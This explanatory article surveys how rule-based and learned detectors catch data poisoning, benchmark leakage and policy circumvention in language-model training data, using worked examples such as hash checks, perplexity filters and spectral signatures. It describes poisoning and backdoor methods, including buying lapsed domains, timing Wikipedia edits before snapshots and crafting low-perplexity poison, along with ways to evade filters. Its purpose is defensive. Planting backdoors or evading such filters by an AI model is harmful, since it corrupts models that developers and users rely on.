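# Combining Rules and Machine Learning to Detect Data Poisoning, Hidden Leakage and Policy Circumvention in AI Training

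## What are these detectors meant to catch, and where do they run?

Large language models learn mostly from text their developers did not write, which comes from the public web, datasets shared by other groups, paid annotators and other models. Some of this text should not be used for training, so developers screen it with two kinds of software. A rule is a fixed test written in advance, such as a list of forbidden web addresses, a minimum length, or a match against the hash (a digital fingerprint) of a known bad file. A learned detector is a machine-learning model that scores how suspicious each item is. A hybrid detector uses both to decide whether to keep or discard an item. The term covers a class of designs rather than a single product or standard method.

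The training pipeline includes collecting data, filtering it, training the model and checking the finished model. Detectors can run at almost any step, but what they can inspect changes a good deal along the way. This is easiest to see by following one record, which is a single item of training data, such as a web page or a prompt with its answer.

### One web page's route through training

The developers of most leading models do not release their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of language models released with their data, code, intermediate checkpoints and training logs, so their pipeline is a good one to trace a record through. Suppose the record is a web page that explains quadratic equations.

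At collection, a detector can check each page's address, date and raw file. Many groups work from lists of addresses compiled by others. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, note that attackers may be able to buy some of the domains on such a list and replace the content. A hash stored with each address would show that a page had changed since the list was compiled, but not why, and web pages often change for ordinary reasons.

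Next, software strips out the menus and boilerplate, then applies a chain of filters. *AICC* (2025), which describes a very large web corpus, gives a fairly typical order: remove exact copies by comparing hashes, discard pages in the wrong language, apply heuristic rules about text quality, check addresses and keywords against blacklists, and remove near-copies. Nearly all of these steps use rules, though the language check relies on fastText, a small learned classifier. Other teams use learned models more heavily. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish text model, reports a single pass that combines heuristic filters, the masking of personal details and a learned quality classifier. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports that static rules captured nuances of quality poorly, so the team added language models fine-tuned to score every document on factual accuracy, coherence, safety and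 several other measures.

Ordinary pipelines already use both rules and learned models. Ettinger and colleagues use a rule to drop Wikipedia documents of 25 words or fewer, and a learned classifier to score web pages of educational mathematics, keeping only those that score at least 3 out of 4. However, most of these filters exist to remove poor text, and a quality filter will tend to pass a well-written page regardless of who wrote it or why.

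Most of them are also record-level tests, which judge the page on quadratics without comparing it with other pages. Dataset-level detection looks for patterns across many records, including some that no single record would reveal. If forty sites carry the same odd paragraph, each site may look harmless on its own. The composition of the whole dataset also determines how often the model trains on each page. In one example from Ettinger and colleagues, the team discards the 40% of the data with the lowest quality scores and repeats the top 5% seven times, so a bad page that scored in the top 5% would appear seven times in the training mix.

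In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (word fragment) across the whole data mix, which for Olmo 3 is up to 5.9 trillion tokens. At this stage, inspectors can examine the training code, the intermediate checkpoints, and the job's metadata: who started it, which dataset version and starting model it used, and how much computing it took. A shorter stage, midtraining, follows on 100 billion tokens of selected material. For the final version of that mix, Ettinger and colleagues added decontamination, which removes text that overlaps with test questions. If the page on quadratics quotes a problem from a mathematics benchmark, this step should remove it. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* reports that decontamination was deleting too much, so its developers added a whitelist of permitted word sequences.

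A fine-tuning record may be a question with a model answer, a pair of answers ranked by an annotator, or a problem whose solution a program can check. There is far less of this data than of web text, which should make it easier to vet, but *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that organisations typically get it from crowdsourcing or open-source communities, and that the difficulty of vetting it gives attackers an opening. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own data. Detectors can then also use the job metadata, such as the customer's identity and declared purpose, as evidence.

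Evaluators usually test each of these stages separately. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies tampering with both the instruction data and the ranked answers. It recommends end-to-end audits because tampering at one stage can interact with tampering at another.

By the time of the release check, the page no longer exists as a separate record, and its influence is spread through the model's weights. A post-training audit tests the model itself for signs of tampering with its training. Vassilev and colleagues describe a related technique that starts much earlier, in which privacy auditors plant canaries (synthetic, easily recognisable records) in the training set and later measure their presence in the model's output. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists canary tests among the defences for pretraining. For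 fine-tuning, it adds alignment regression tests, which compare a model's safety behaviour before and after the change.

### Poisoning, leakage and circumvention

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. Vassilev and colleagues mention, for example, a code assistant that recommends insecure code because somebody tampered with its training examples. Often the aim is a backdoor, which is poisoned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a cue called the trigger, so a developer who tests the model without the trigger sees nothing wrong.

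Hidden leakage occurs when information that should have been kept out reaches a model through training, and ordinary metrics do not reveal it. This can happen accidentally, as when a student posts a benchmark's questions and answers online and a crawler collects the page. The model's test score then rises, as the developer hoped it would. Ettinger and colleagues cite evidence that when midtraining data contains the evaluation, spurious rewards in later training can work as well as rewards for correct answers. An experimenter may therefore credit a training method with gains that came from the leak. Confidential material, such as a company's customer files, can also get into a model by accident.

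Policy circumvention means getting data or a training job past rules on what developers may train on, or for what purpose. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, quotes a notice from the publisher Ringier Axel Springer Polska that requires explicit consent for scraping its site to train AI. A developer that has promised to honour such notices, and then takes the publisher's articles from a site that copied them, has circumvented its own rule. The violation can't be found in the articles themselves, because the same text would be allowed with the publisher's consent. Training jobs can also be identical whether or not they break a rule. Vassilev and colleagues use the term "fine-tuning circumvention" for attacks that remove a model's refusals by further training, but a safety researcher might run the same job with permission.

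Poisoners may study the filters and adapt to them. A test set copied by accident involves no adversary, but it may be reworded or translated. Detecting policy circumvention requires the policy itself, plus facts about consent and purpose that are often not recorded. These categories can overlap. For example, a contractor who slips test answers into a fine-tuning set to earn a bonus has leaked test material and probably broken a policy too.

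### Misuse detection and anomaly detection

The two families of detector are older than language models and come from intrusion detection, the branch of computer security that searches activity logs for signs of a break-in. Evidence from that field concerns computer users and programs, so it applies to training data only by analogy.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) distinguishes signature detection from anomaly detection. Signature detection, also called misuse detection, searches for known traces of behaviour defined in advance as undesirable. Anomaly detection treats anything unusual for a given user or machine as suspect. Signatures are quick and efficient on known attacks, but they need frequent updating and have difficulty with new ones. Anomaly detectors can catch a new attack or an insider's abuse of legitimate privileges, but they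 take up computing resources. An attacker can also gradually train them to accept his activities as normal, which is a kind of data poisoning.

SRI International, a research institute, started with the statistical approach. Its *History* dates the work to 1983, when researchers began profiling users of IBM mainframes and showed that they could tell one user from another by behaviour alone. Expert rules came later in the decade, in a prototype named IDES. Its successor, NIDES, ran both kinds of analysis and merged their results in a component called the Resolver. Los Alamos National Laboratory built a system around rules. *NADIR*, by Hochberg, Jackson and colleagues, describes comparing weekly profiles of network activity with expert rules that define security policy. The "AD" in the system's name stands for "anomaly detection", so the term was not used only for statistical methods.

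Axelsson traces the proposal to combine the methods to Halme and Kahn (1988) and Lunt (1988), who wanted a complete system that could detect a wide array of violations. Anderson, Frivold and Valdes (1995) argued in *Next-generation Intrusion Detection Expert System (NIDES)* that statistics could expose intrusions that exploited unknown weaknesses, while explicit rules were more efficient for known ones.

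Misuse detection and anomaly detection correspond only loosely to rules and machine learning. Sen and Mehtab (2020), in *Machine Learning Applications in Misuse and Anomaly Detection*, review a series of misuse detectors that learn from past attacks, using neural networks, decision trees and other methods. Learned detectors for training data divide in the same way. Some learn from labelled examples of what to reject, while anomaly detectors model ordinary data and flag whatever departs from it. The Polish pipeline in *PLLuM* uses both kinds, with a quality classifier trained on documents that people had annotated and a perplexity filter, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. Signatures can also raise false alarms. In an example from Sen and Mehtab, a legitimate user who forgets a password and tries several times produces the same pattern as a break-in.

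### Counting hits and false alarms

An old experiment supplies real numbers for some of the standard measures. Anderson and colleagues report on a project named Safeguard, whose task resembles the detection of policy circumvention: to catch people running unapproved programs on exported computers that they could use only for approved ones. The statistical part of NIDES, working without the rules, detected simulated masquerading programs in 101 of 130 trials, with a false-positive rate of 1.3%. Suppose that 20,000 innocent items had passed through the detector along with those 130. (The 20,000 is invented, to make the arithmetic concrete.)

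| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real violations | 101 | 29 | 130 |
| Innocent items | 260 | 19,740 | 20,000 |
| Total | 361 | 19,769 | 20,130 |

The detection rate, which many papers call recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of real violations that the detector flags, 101 out of 130, or 78%. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent items that it flags, 260 out of 20,000. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real violations, 101 out of 361, or 28%. Axelsson calls this the "Bayesian detection rate". The base rate is the share of all items that are real violations, 130 out of 20,130, or about 0.65%. If the detection rate and false-positive rate stay the same, precision falls as violations become rarer.

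Most rules return a yes or a no, but a learned detector returns a score, and somebody has to choose the cut-off above which an item is flagged. Lowering the cut-off catches more violations but also flags more innocent items. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random violation scores above a random innocent item, so it summarises the scores without fixing a cut-off. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a detector that scores every violation above every innocent item gets 1. For example, if two violations score 0.9 and 0.4 and three innocent items score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the violation scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC doesn't depend on how common violations are, so a detector with an excellent AUROC can still have poor precision when violations are rare.

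Anderson and colleagues proposed a division of labour for detecting break-ins that has a counterpart for training data: rules catch known violations, and learned detectors catch subtler ones. Rules should therefore have a high detection rate and few false positives on violations that somebody has already described. On violations that nobody has described, learned detectors should find more than rules do at the same false-positive rate. There is reason to doubt both expectations. Sen and Mehtab warn that a slight variation on a known attack can defeat signature detection altogether. Violations that seem subtle to a human reader may or may not stand out statistically to a learned detector. The Alan Turing Institute's short guide, *Data Poisoning Detection*, cautions that sophisticated poison can closely mimic benign data, while legitimate but unusual records set off false alarms.

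## What can a fixed rule catch, and what does it miss?

Every fixed rule gives a yes or a no based only on properties that somebody specified in advance. Olmo 3's length rule for Wikipedia documents, for example, only counts words. Other rules compare a file's hash with a stored hash, a web address with a list of addresses, or a string of characters with a pattern. A match can be a reason to keep a file, if it is the one the developer expected, or to discard it, if it is on a list of illegal images.

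Fixed rules usually take little computing power, so a developer can apply them to every record, and they give the same answer each time. When a rule rejects a record, the rule is the explanation, and a colleague or an outside auditor can check it by running the test again. It is much harder to explain why a learned detector gave a page a score of 0.83. However, whoever writes a rule has to know what to look for and describe it in a form that a simple program can match.

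### Comparing a download with its hash

Many image datasets are published as lists of web addresses with captions. Users download the pictures themselves, because distributing them would take too much storage or raise copyright and privacy problems. LAION-5B, for example, lists about five billion images. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on such datasets. The list stays fixed, but anyone who buys an expired domain on it can put different pictures at the old addresses, and the dataset will pair them with the old captions. The paper calls this split-view poisoning because the person who compiled the list and the person who downloads from it see different pictures.

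"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" estimates that in 2023, $60 would have bought enough lapsed domains to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M. In a local simulation, the researchers replaced only 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M, and the trained model misclassified the targeted image 60% of the time. They also bought some of the lapsed domains, served only error messages from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

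Their proposed defence is a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. When listing an image, the publisher computes *h* = *H*(*x*) from the file's exact content *x* and publishes *h* next to the address. After downloading a file *x′*, the user computes *H*(*x′*) and keeps the file only if the result equals *h*. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If a domain's new owner replaces the original image, the replacement will therefore fail the check.

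The check also rejects harmless changes. If a website re-encodes its pictures to save space, crops them, or uploads sharper versions, their hashes no longer match. Carlini and colleagues compared the original files of Conceptual Captions 3M, a 2018 dataset, with a fresh download in 2023. Of the 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online and only 1.1 million matched their hashes. A user who applied the rule would have discarded 1.8 million images, about 62% of those still available.

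To see whether any of those changes were attacks, Carlini and colleagues searched the dataset for domains with more than ten images where both the images and the owner had changed. Exact hashes turned up three candidates. One belonged to a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement. The other two had let their registration lapse but had kept the same owner, and had re-encoded their images. The rule would therefore have removed a large part of the dataset without stopping any attack that the search could find, though it would at least have removed the advertisements, which didn't match the old captions.

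A perceptual hash summarises what a picture looks like, so resizing the picture barely changes the hash. COYO-700M includes hashes of this type. But an attacker can alter a picture substantially while preserving its perceptual hash, so Carlini and colleagues did not consider perceptual hashing a meaningful defence against poisoning. It does seem useful against accidental damage.

A matching hash shows only that the file is the one the publisher listed. If the content was already bad when it was listed, the hash will still match. For example, developers train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, and a malicious edit made shortly before a snapshot stays in it even if an editor reverts the edit minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have got edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, ignoring practical obstacles such as bans and limits on editing.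 They calculated that a different rule, holding each snapshot for a day instead of five minutes and applying trusted moderators' corrections before release, would raise the share of vandalism removed from 50% to 90%.

### Adoption since 2023

After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions 3M, published SHA-256 hashes of their images. The researchers also added a verification option to img2dataset, the most widely used download tool. *DataComp* (2023) describes CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion images with captions. Each entry has a SHA-256 field labelled as a safeguard against poisoning, but people still have to download the images individually. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) notes that this way of distributing data exposes users to poisoning, and reports that 9.8 million of the 12.8 million images in CommonPool's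 smallest version were still accessible.

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written jointly with agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, advises curators to attach a hash to all the raw data they list and users to discard any data that fails the check. Smaller projects supply hashes too. *UMAMI* (2026), a benchmark of food images and dietary records, provides them for images that users must download from their original sources. It also notes that a hash can verify a file but can't restore a missing one.

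Some datasets still come without hashes. Carlini and colleagues list three large ones that appeared after the first version of their paper. Publishing hashes also achieves little if users don't check them. Two older face datasets, FaceScrub and PubFig, already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one checked them.

The hash must also come from a trustworthy source, because if an intruder can replace both a file and the hash published beside it, the new file will pass the test. *Caleta* (2026), which describes a tool for checking model files, makes the general point that the comparison is only as secure as the way the user obtained the expected hash. Digital signatures help by tying a file to a named publisher. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) cites NVIDIA's July 2025 announcement that it signs all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue.

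Hashes are particularly useful for audits. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype that records hashes of the dataset and the finished model for each training job and signs the record. An outsider can later upload a dataset and check whether it matches the record. A match doesn't prove that the model was trained honestly. Auditors can check ordinary software by recompiling it and comparing the results, but training the same model twice doesn't normally produce identical files. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) therefore warns that an attacker who controls the training machines could produce a backdoored model with valid records.

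All of this depends on having a trusted original. A general crawl of the web, the source of most of the text used to train language models, has none. The NSA acknowledges that there is nothing to attach a hash to, and recommends that organisations without the resources to vet web-crawled data avoid it until trust infrastructure exists. Developers who train on such data anyway must rely on other rules.

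### Formats and addresses

A format check compares a file or record with a description of what it should look like. *Theia* (2026) describes downloading 100,000 images from the web addresses listed in another dataset. Some downloads stop halfway, and some websites return an error page that the software saves as if it were an image. *Theia*'s downloader writes each file under a temporary name and renames it only after verifying that it is complete. This provides little security, but it keeps many unusable files out of the training set.

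Validity checks can be much more demanding when the subject has strict rules of its own. *TheBioCollection* (Seo, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes a biology corpus of 52.6 billion tokens. Software removes malformed molecules and protein sequences from it. Records about one molecule binding to another must satisfy constraints on how the two touch. Records for the task of finding a feature in a stretch of DNA are kept only if the answer can be recovered unambiguously from the sequence.

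The same pipeline removes duplicates by giving each record a key, such as a hash of its text or the standard identifier of a molecule, and dropping any record whose key has already appeared. The choice of key matters because chemists can write ethanol as CCO or OCC. A hash of the raw text would treat the two as different substances, while a standard identifier would treat them as the same. Seo and colleagues also use exact matching to keep their test questions out of the training data. Other developers often do this by counting overlapping words.

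Format checks don't establish that a record is true. A protein sequence can be well formed and still come with a false description of what the protein does. A poisoner who has read the specification can easily produce valid records, so format checks mainly protect against accidents and careless attackers.

Source rules compare a record's web address, or only its domain, with a list of sites to reject or accept. They are very fast and can remove a whole site at once. But the list reflects somebody's judgement about an address at a particular time, and Carlini and colleagues showed how easily the owner can change afterwards. It is also not obvious how to compile the list. Carlini and colleagues called any notion of which domains to trust "ad-hoc at best", and two years later the NSA described such judgements as "ad-hoc and insufficient". The NSA suggests looking for consensus instead, for example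 by trusting an image and its caption only when the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them.

### Passwords, keys and personal details

Rules can catch many credentials because software companies give them a distinctive form. An API key, which lets a program use a company's service, may have a fixed length and start with the same few characters. A scanner compares every string in the text with a set of such patterns.

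Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, reports a scan by Truffle Security, which makes software that detects exposed credentials. The company scanned the December 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages on which DeepSeek and many other developers train. Despite the title, it had no access to DeepSeek's own files. The edition held 2.67 billion pages, or 400 terabytes, and 20 servers with 16 processors each were enough to scan it. The scan found 11,908 working credentials on 2.76 million pages, about one page in a thousand.

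The scanner tried to authenticate each match with the relevant service and counted a credential as working only if that succeeded. Leon notes that far more strings merely resembled credentials. Some of those will be expired keys, and others will be dummy values from tutorials. The pattern alone can't distinguish them from working credentials, so the count needed the authentication test to be credible.

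Whether the second test is useful depends on the filter's purpose. Working credentials matter most if the developer is worried that a model will reveal somebody's password. But if the concern is that a model will learn to write passwords directly into code, then as Leon points out, a dead key is as bad an example as a live one, and the developer should remove both. The scan also found a single key 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains. A rule that treats repetition across many sites as evidence of reliability would classify that key as reliable.

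Personal data is harder to detect with fixed rules. A rule can recognise an e-mail address by its form, and a payment card number by its length and its last digit, which is a checksum of the others. But such rules also flag harmless text, because one in ten random numbers of the right length passes the checksum, and many of the e-mail addresses on the web are business contacts published on purpose. Rules can also miss real personal data. A medical history written in ordinary sentences may identify a patient by her village and job without containing any string that a pattern could match.

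### Scanning model files for malicious code

Training often starts from a model that someone else has published, and the model file itself can be dangerous. Pickle, a common format for saving objects in the programming language Python, stores instructions that the computer carries out when it loads the file. Those instructions can call almost any function, including one that steals passwords. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in about 45% of the popular repositories on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Safer formats store only the model's weights, but many developers still use pickle.

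A rule for such files can use a denylist or an allowlist. A scanner typically uses a denylist and raises an alarm if a file calls any function on a list of dangerous ones. A restricted loader uses an allowlist and refuses to run anything that isn't on it. Kellas and colleagues compared both approaches on 84 malicious and 252 harmless files. Their own tool, PickleBall, analyses the code of each software library to work out a separate allowlist for it.

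| Tool | Type of list | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Denylist | 9 of 84 (10.7%) | 16 of 252 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | Denylist | 40 of 84 (47.6%) | 0 of 252 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Allowlist | 0 of 84 | 95 of 252 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | Allowlist for each library | 0 of 84 | 51 of 252 (20.2%) |

The denylists failed mainly because they were incomplete. Five of the nine files that ModelScan missed used functions that were not on its list. Three others brought in more content during loading, which a scanner that only reads the file could not inspect. ModelTracer runs the file and monitors its behavior, but it raised an alarm for only a few kinds of action, which did not include harmful file reads and writes. Adding the missing entries would help with these files, but Kellas and colleagues regard the problem as fundamental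 because no denylist can be complete.

The allowlists missed no malicious files, but they also blocked harmless ones, which can lead developers to turn the protection off. The maintainers of flair, a language-processing library, turned off PyTorch's restricted loader because it would not load their models. Anyone loading a flair model then had to depend on a scanner, and Hugging Face's scanner marked a popular, harmless flair model as suspicious. Kellas and colleagues had to read through the model's operations and the library's source code to confirm that it was safe, which is a lot to expect of every user. PickleBall blocks fewer harmless files because its lists fit the library. Most of the 51 it did block came from two libraries that refer to the same component by different names.

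For somebody who has to load files from strangers, the allowlist looks like the better default. Although it had zero misses out of 84, Kellas and colleagues accept that an attacker might find a harmful combination of permitted functions. These tools look for code that attacks the computer, so a file can pass all of them and still contain a model with a backdoor in its weights.

### Altered copies and innocent matches

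Fixed rules miss violations that are not on their list, and they can also miss a listed violation if its surface has changed. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) gives an accidental example from datasets that turn the code of Android apps into pictures to train malware classifiers. In one of them, MalVis, no two app files have the same hash. Yet 15.6% of its 1.3 million pictures are duplicates, because developers repackage the same code with a new signature or new metadata, which changes the file's hash but not the picture. In a simple random split, 14.2% of the test pictures were identical to pictures in the training set. The hash check worked correctly, but it compared app files rather than the pictures the model would see.

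The natural response is to match more loosely, as Amazon appears to do when it scans public web data for known images of child sexual abuse before training on it. The company compares each item with a database of hashes. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, quotes a spokesperson who said that Amazon deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold". This implies some form of similarity matching, because a cryptographic hash either matches or doesn't. Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, explains that such a scan can produce false matches if the threshold is low enough.

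In a letter to the chairman of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon (2026) disclosed that the scan had flagged 1,098,047 items in 2025, all of which it removed from the data and reported to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 of them, a precision of 0.4%, and the rest were innocent. According to the company's transparency report, it scanned "billions of pieces", so the rule flagged fewer than one item in a thousand.

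The harm to the training set was probably slight, since losing a million harmless images out of billions hardly matters, and a developer has good reason to be cautious about this kind of material. The people who received the reports were worse off. The National Center told Bloomberg that the reports were "inactionable" because Amazon had not included where the images came from. A hash match identifies a file or something that resembles it, so whoever runs the scan must keep the address separately so that someone can follow up. Amazon has since retracted the false reports, supplied addresses for the confirmed images where it had them, and added more filters to its pipeline.

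## How does a learned detector decide that data is suspicious?

A similarity threshold like Amazon's turns a yes-or-no rule into a score with a cut-off. Learned detectors also produce scores, but derive them from example data or a trained model, so nobody has to describe every violation in advance. In practice, the three main families differ in what the developer has to supply: labelled violations, ordinary data, or a written standard.

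### What the developer has to supply

Suppose somebody has slipped a bad record into the fine-tuning data for a coding assistant. In the prompt, a user asks how to download a file. The code in the answer works, but it turns off the check that the website is genuine.

A supervised classifier learns from records that people have already labelled as violations or as innocent. Software turns each record into a list of numbers, *h*. Training then adjusts a list of weights, *w*, and a constant, *b*, until the score

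*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*·*h* + *b*)))

is close to 1 for the violations and close to 0 for the rest. If the labelled violations include insecure code, the classifier has a good chance of catching the bad download, even if the exact lines are new to it. There is much less reason to expect it to catch a different kind of violation, such as a slanted answer about an election. Occasionally a classifier gets lucky. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes running one of NVIDIA's text-quality classifiers on a set of poisoned records, and it rated all of them as low quality. Nobody had trained it to find poison, but the researchers had made no attempt to disguise theirs, and it apparently read badly.

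An anomaly detector needs only ordinary data, so in principle it could catch a violation that nobody has imagined, as long as the violation is rare. It might miss the bad download, because plenty of innocent tutorials switch off the same check to keep their examples short. The ordinary data can be a sample that the developer trusts. Often no such sample exists, so the developer assumes that most of the suspect dataset is innocent and looks for unusual examples in it. This is more convenient, but any poison in the dataset helps define what counts as normal.

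An LLM judge needs a written standard, such as "flag any answer that weakens security without telling the user". The developer puts the standard and the record into a prompt, and a large language model returns a verdict or a score, often with a reason. The developer can cover a new kind of violation just by adding a sentence to the standard. The judge may also detect violations that the standard describes only in general terms, since a capable model has already learned why switching off the check is dangerous. But it can use only what is in the prompt and what it learned in training, so a judge that reads records one at a time will not detect that the same peculiar phrase appears in a hundred others. Running a large model on every record also takes far more compute than comparing hashes.

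The families overlap in practice. For example, *JoyAI-LLM Flash* scores documents with fine-tuned language models that are built like LLM judges but trained like classifiers.

### Perplexity and loss

Perplexity is probably the simplest anomaly score for text. A language model reads the record and gives a probability to each token in turn, based on the tokens before it. For a record of *n* tokens, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ,

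perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁) ).

Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the tokens in a text. Suppose a model gives four tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. This is equivalent to choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. If somebody replaces the last token with one that has a probability of 1/1024, the perplexity rises to 16.

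One strange token has much less effect in a long record. In a 400-token text that would otherwise have a perplexity of 4, it raises the perplexity only to about 4.06. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) deals with a related problem in documents that a chatbot looks up while answering, rather than in training data. Its filter splits each text into two chunks, then checks the difference between their perplexities and the higher of the two.

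Developers usually set the threshold for suspicious data at a percentile of the scores for trusted data. *BhashaGuard* (2026), a study of poisoned Hindi text, measures perplexity separately with GPT-2, Gemma-2B and LLaMA-2, and flags any sentence whose perplexity is above the 95th percentile for clean sentences. This threshold therefore flags about 5% of clean text, or 50,000 of every million clean records.

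A perplexity cut-off has to be set using the same model and the same kind of text it will be applied to. *Winter Soldier* proposes perplexity filtering against its own poison, which had an average perplexity of 8.6 under Llama 3.2 8B. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), ordinary answers averaged 14.1 under a different model, Gemma2-27B, so a cut-off set for one project would make no sense in the other.

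High-loss filtering uses nearly the same arithmetic. A record's loss is the average of −ln *p* over its tokens, which is the logarithm of its perplexity (1.39 and 2.77 for the two short sentences above). But the probabilities come from the model being trained on the suspect data, and if a record has a prompt and an answer, the filter may count only the answer's tokens. The developer trains the model for a while, ranks the records by loss, and discards those with the highest. The idea is that a poisoned record contradicts the many clean records like it, so the model should be slow to fit the poisoned one.

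The timing of the measurement matters because the model fits almost nothing well at the very start of training, and after many passes it may have memorised the poison along with everything else. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes ranking records after two passes through the data, and its poison had lower loss and perplexity than clean records.

### Embeddings and isolation forests

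Perplexity and loss reduce a record to a single number, but most other anomaly detectors start from a longer description. When a neural network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. In an image classifier, activations in the early layers mostly reflect simple features such as edges, while those in later layers reflect whatever helps the network choose its answer. An embedding is a list of activations used as a summary of the whole input. It may contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, which serve as coordinates, and inputs that the network treats as similar end up close together.

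Once every record is a point in space, a detector can look for points that lie apart from the others. An isolation forest does this by drawing a random sample of points, picking one coordinate at random, and cutting the sample in two at a random value of that coordinate. It keeps cutting the pieces in the same way until every point is alone, which takes few cuts for points that lie apart. It then repeats the process with new samples, often a hundred times or more.

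Suppose five records have the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100. The first cut, placed at random between 1 and 100, has a 96 in 99 chance of falling between 4 and 100, which would isolate the outlier immediately. The other points typically take several cuts to isolate. If a point takes *l* cuts on average, and *c* is the average expected for a sample of that size, its score is 2 to the power −*l*/*c*. Scores near 1 are suspicious, and ordinary points score around 0.5 or less.

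The distance between records depends on the network that produced the embeddings. A general-purpose text model tends to arrange records by topic, so a cookery question in a mathematics dataset will stand out, while a wrong answer to a mathematics question may not. Isolation forests also have trouble with anomalies that are clustered together. If forty poisoned records all lie near 100, it takes many cuts to separate any of them from its neighbours, so they look less anomalous. Drawing smaller samples helps, because few of the forty will then be in the same sample. A poisoner often needs to repeat something to teach it to a model, so searching for suspicious groups of records is useful as well as searching for suspicious individual records.

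### Spectral signatures

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) introduced a way to find such groups in the training data of image classifiers. The attacker adds a small mark to pictures of planes, for example, and labels them as birds, so that the trained network will call any marked picture a bird. The pictures varied too much for their raw pixels to separate the marked ones from the rest. But training strongly pushes the network to amplify the mark, because the mark alone predicts the label. The defender therefore trains a network on the suspect data, including any poisoned pictures, and examines its activations.

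The calculation runs separately for each label. Let *r*₁ to *r*ₙ be the late-layer activations for all *n* records with a given label.

The detector first computes the average, *m*, of the vectors *r*ᵢ and subtracts it from each, which gives centred vectors *c*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − *m*. It then finds the direction in which the centred vectors vary most, which is the vector *v* of length 1 that maximises the sum of (*c*ᵢ·*v*)². Standard software finds *v* by singular value decomposition. The detector scores each record by its squared projection on that direction, (*c*ᵢ·*v*)², and the records with the highest scores are the suspects.

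Real activations have many dimensions, but two are enough to show how the detector works. Here, A to E are clean records and F is poisoned. Their average is (3, 3).

| Record | Activations | After centring | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 2) | (0, −1) | 0.5 |
| B | (2, 3) | (−1, 0) | 0.5 |
| C | (2, 2) | (−1, −1) | 2 |
| D | (1, 2) | (−2, −1) | 4.5 |
| E | (2, 1) | (−1, −2) | 4.5 |
| F | (8, 8) | (5, 5) | 50 |

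The records vary most along the diagonal, *v* = (0.71, 0.71). Their squared projections onto it add up to 62, compared with 2 for the perpendicular direction. F scores 50, more than ten times the score of any clean record.

The direction of greatest variance points towards the poison because the gap between the average clean record and the average poisoned one adds variance along the line that joins them. If a share ε of the records is poisoned and Δ is that gap, the added variance is ε(1 − ε)|Δ|² along the line and zero at right angles to it. In the example, ε is 1/6 and |Δ|² is 72, so the gap contributes 10 of the total variance of 10.33 in that direction. If this contribution is larger than the natural variation within the groups, *v* will lie close to the line between the averages.

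Tran and colleagues proved that the method works whenever |Δ|² is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper limit on each group's variance in any direction. This guarantee requires a larger gap when the poison is rarer, about 11 standard deviations with 5% poison and about 24 with 1%. The method may also work with smaller gaps, and they did not try to find the best constant.

The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They added 250 or 500 marked pictures to one class of the training data. The trained network gave the attacker's label to most marked test pictures, often more than 90% of them. The defence then removed the highest-scoring training pictures and retrained the network. In nine of the sixteen runs in the main results, it removed every marked picture. In the worst run, 57 of the 250 marked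 pictures remained, but the attack's success rate still fell from 74% to 2%. The method also worked when the researchers made the clean data more varied by merging cats and dogs into a single class of pets.

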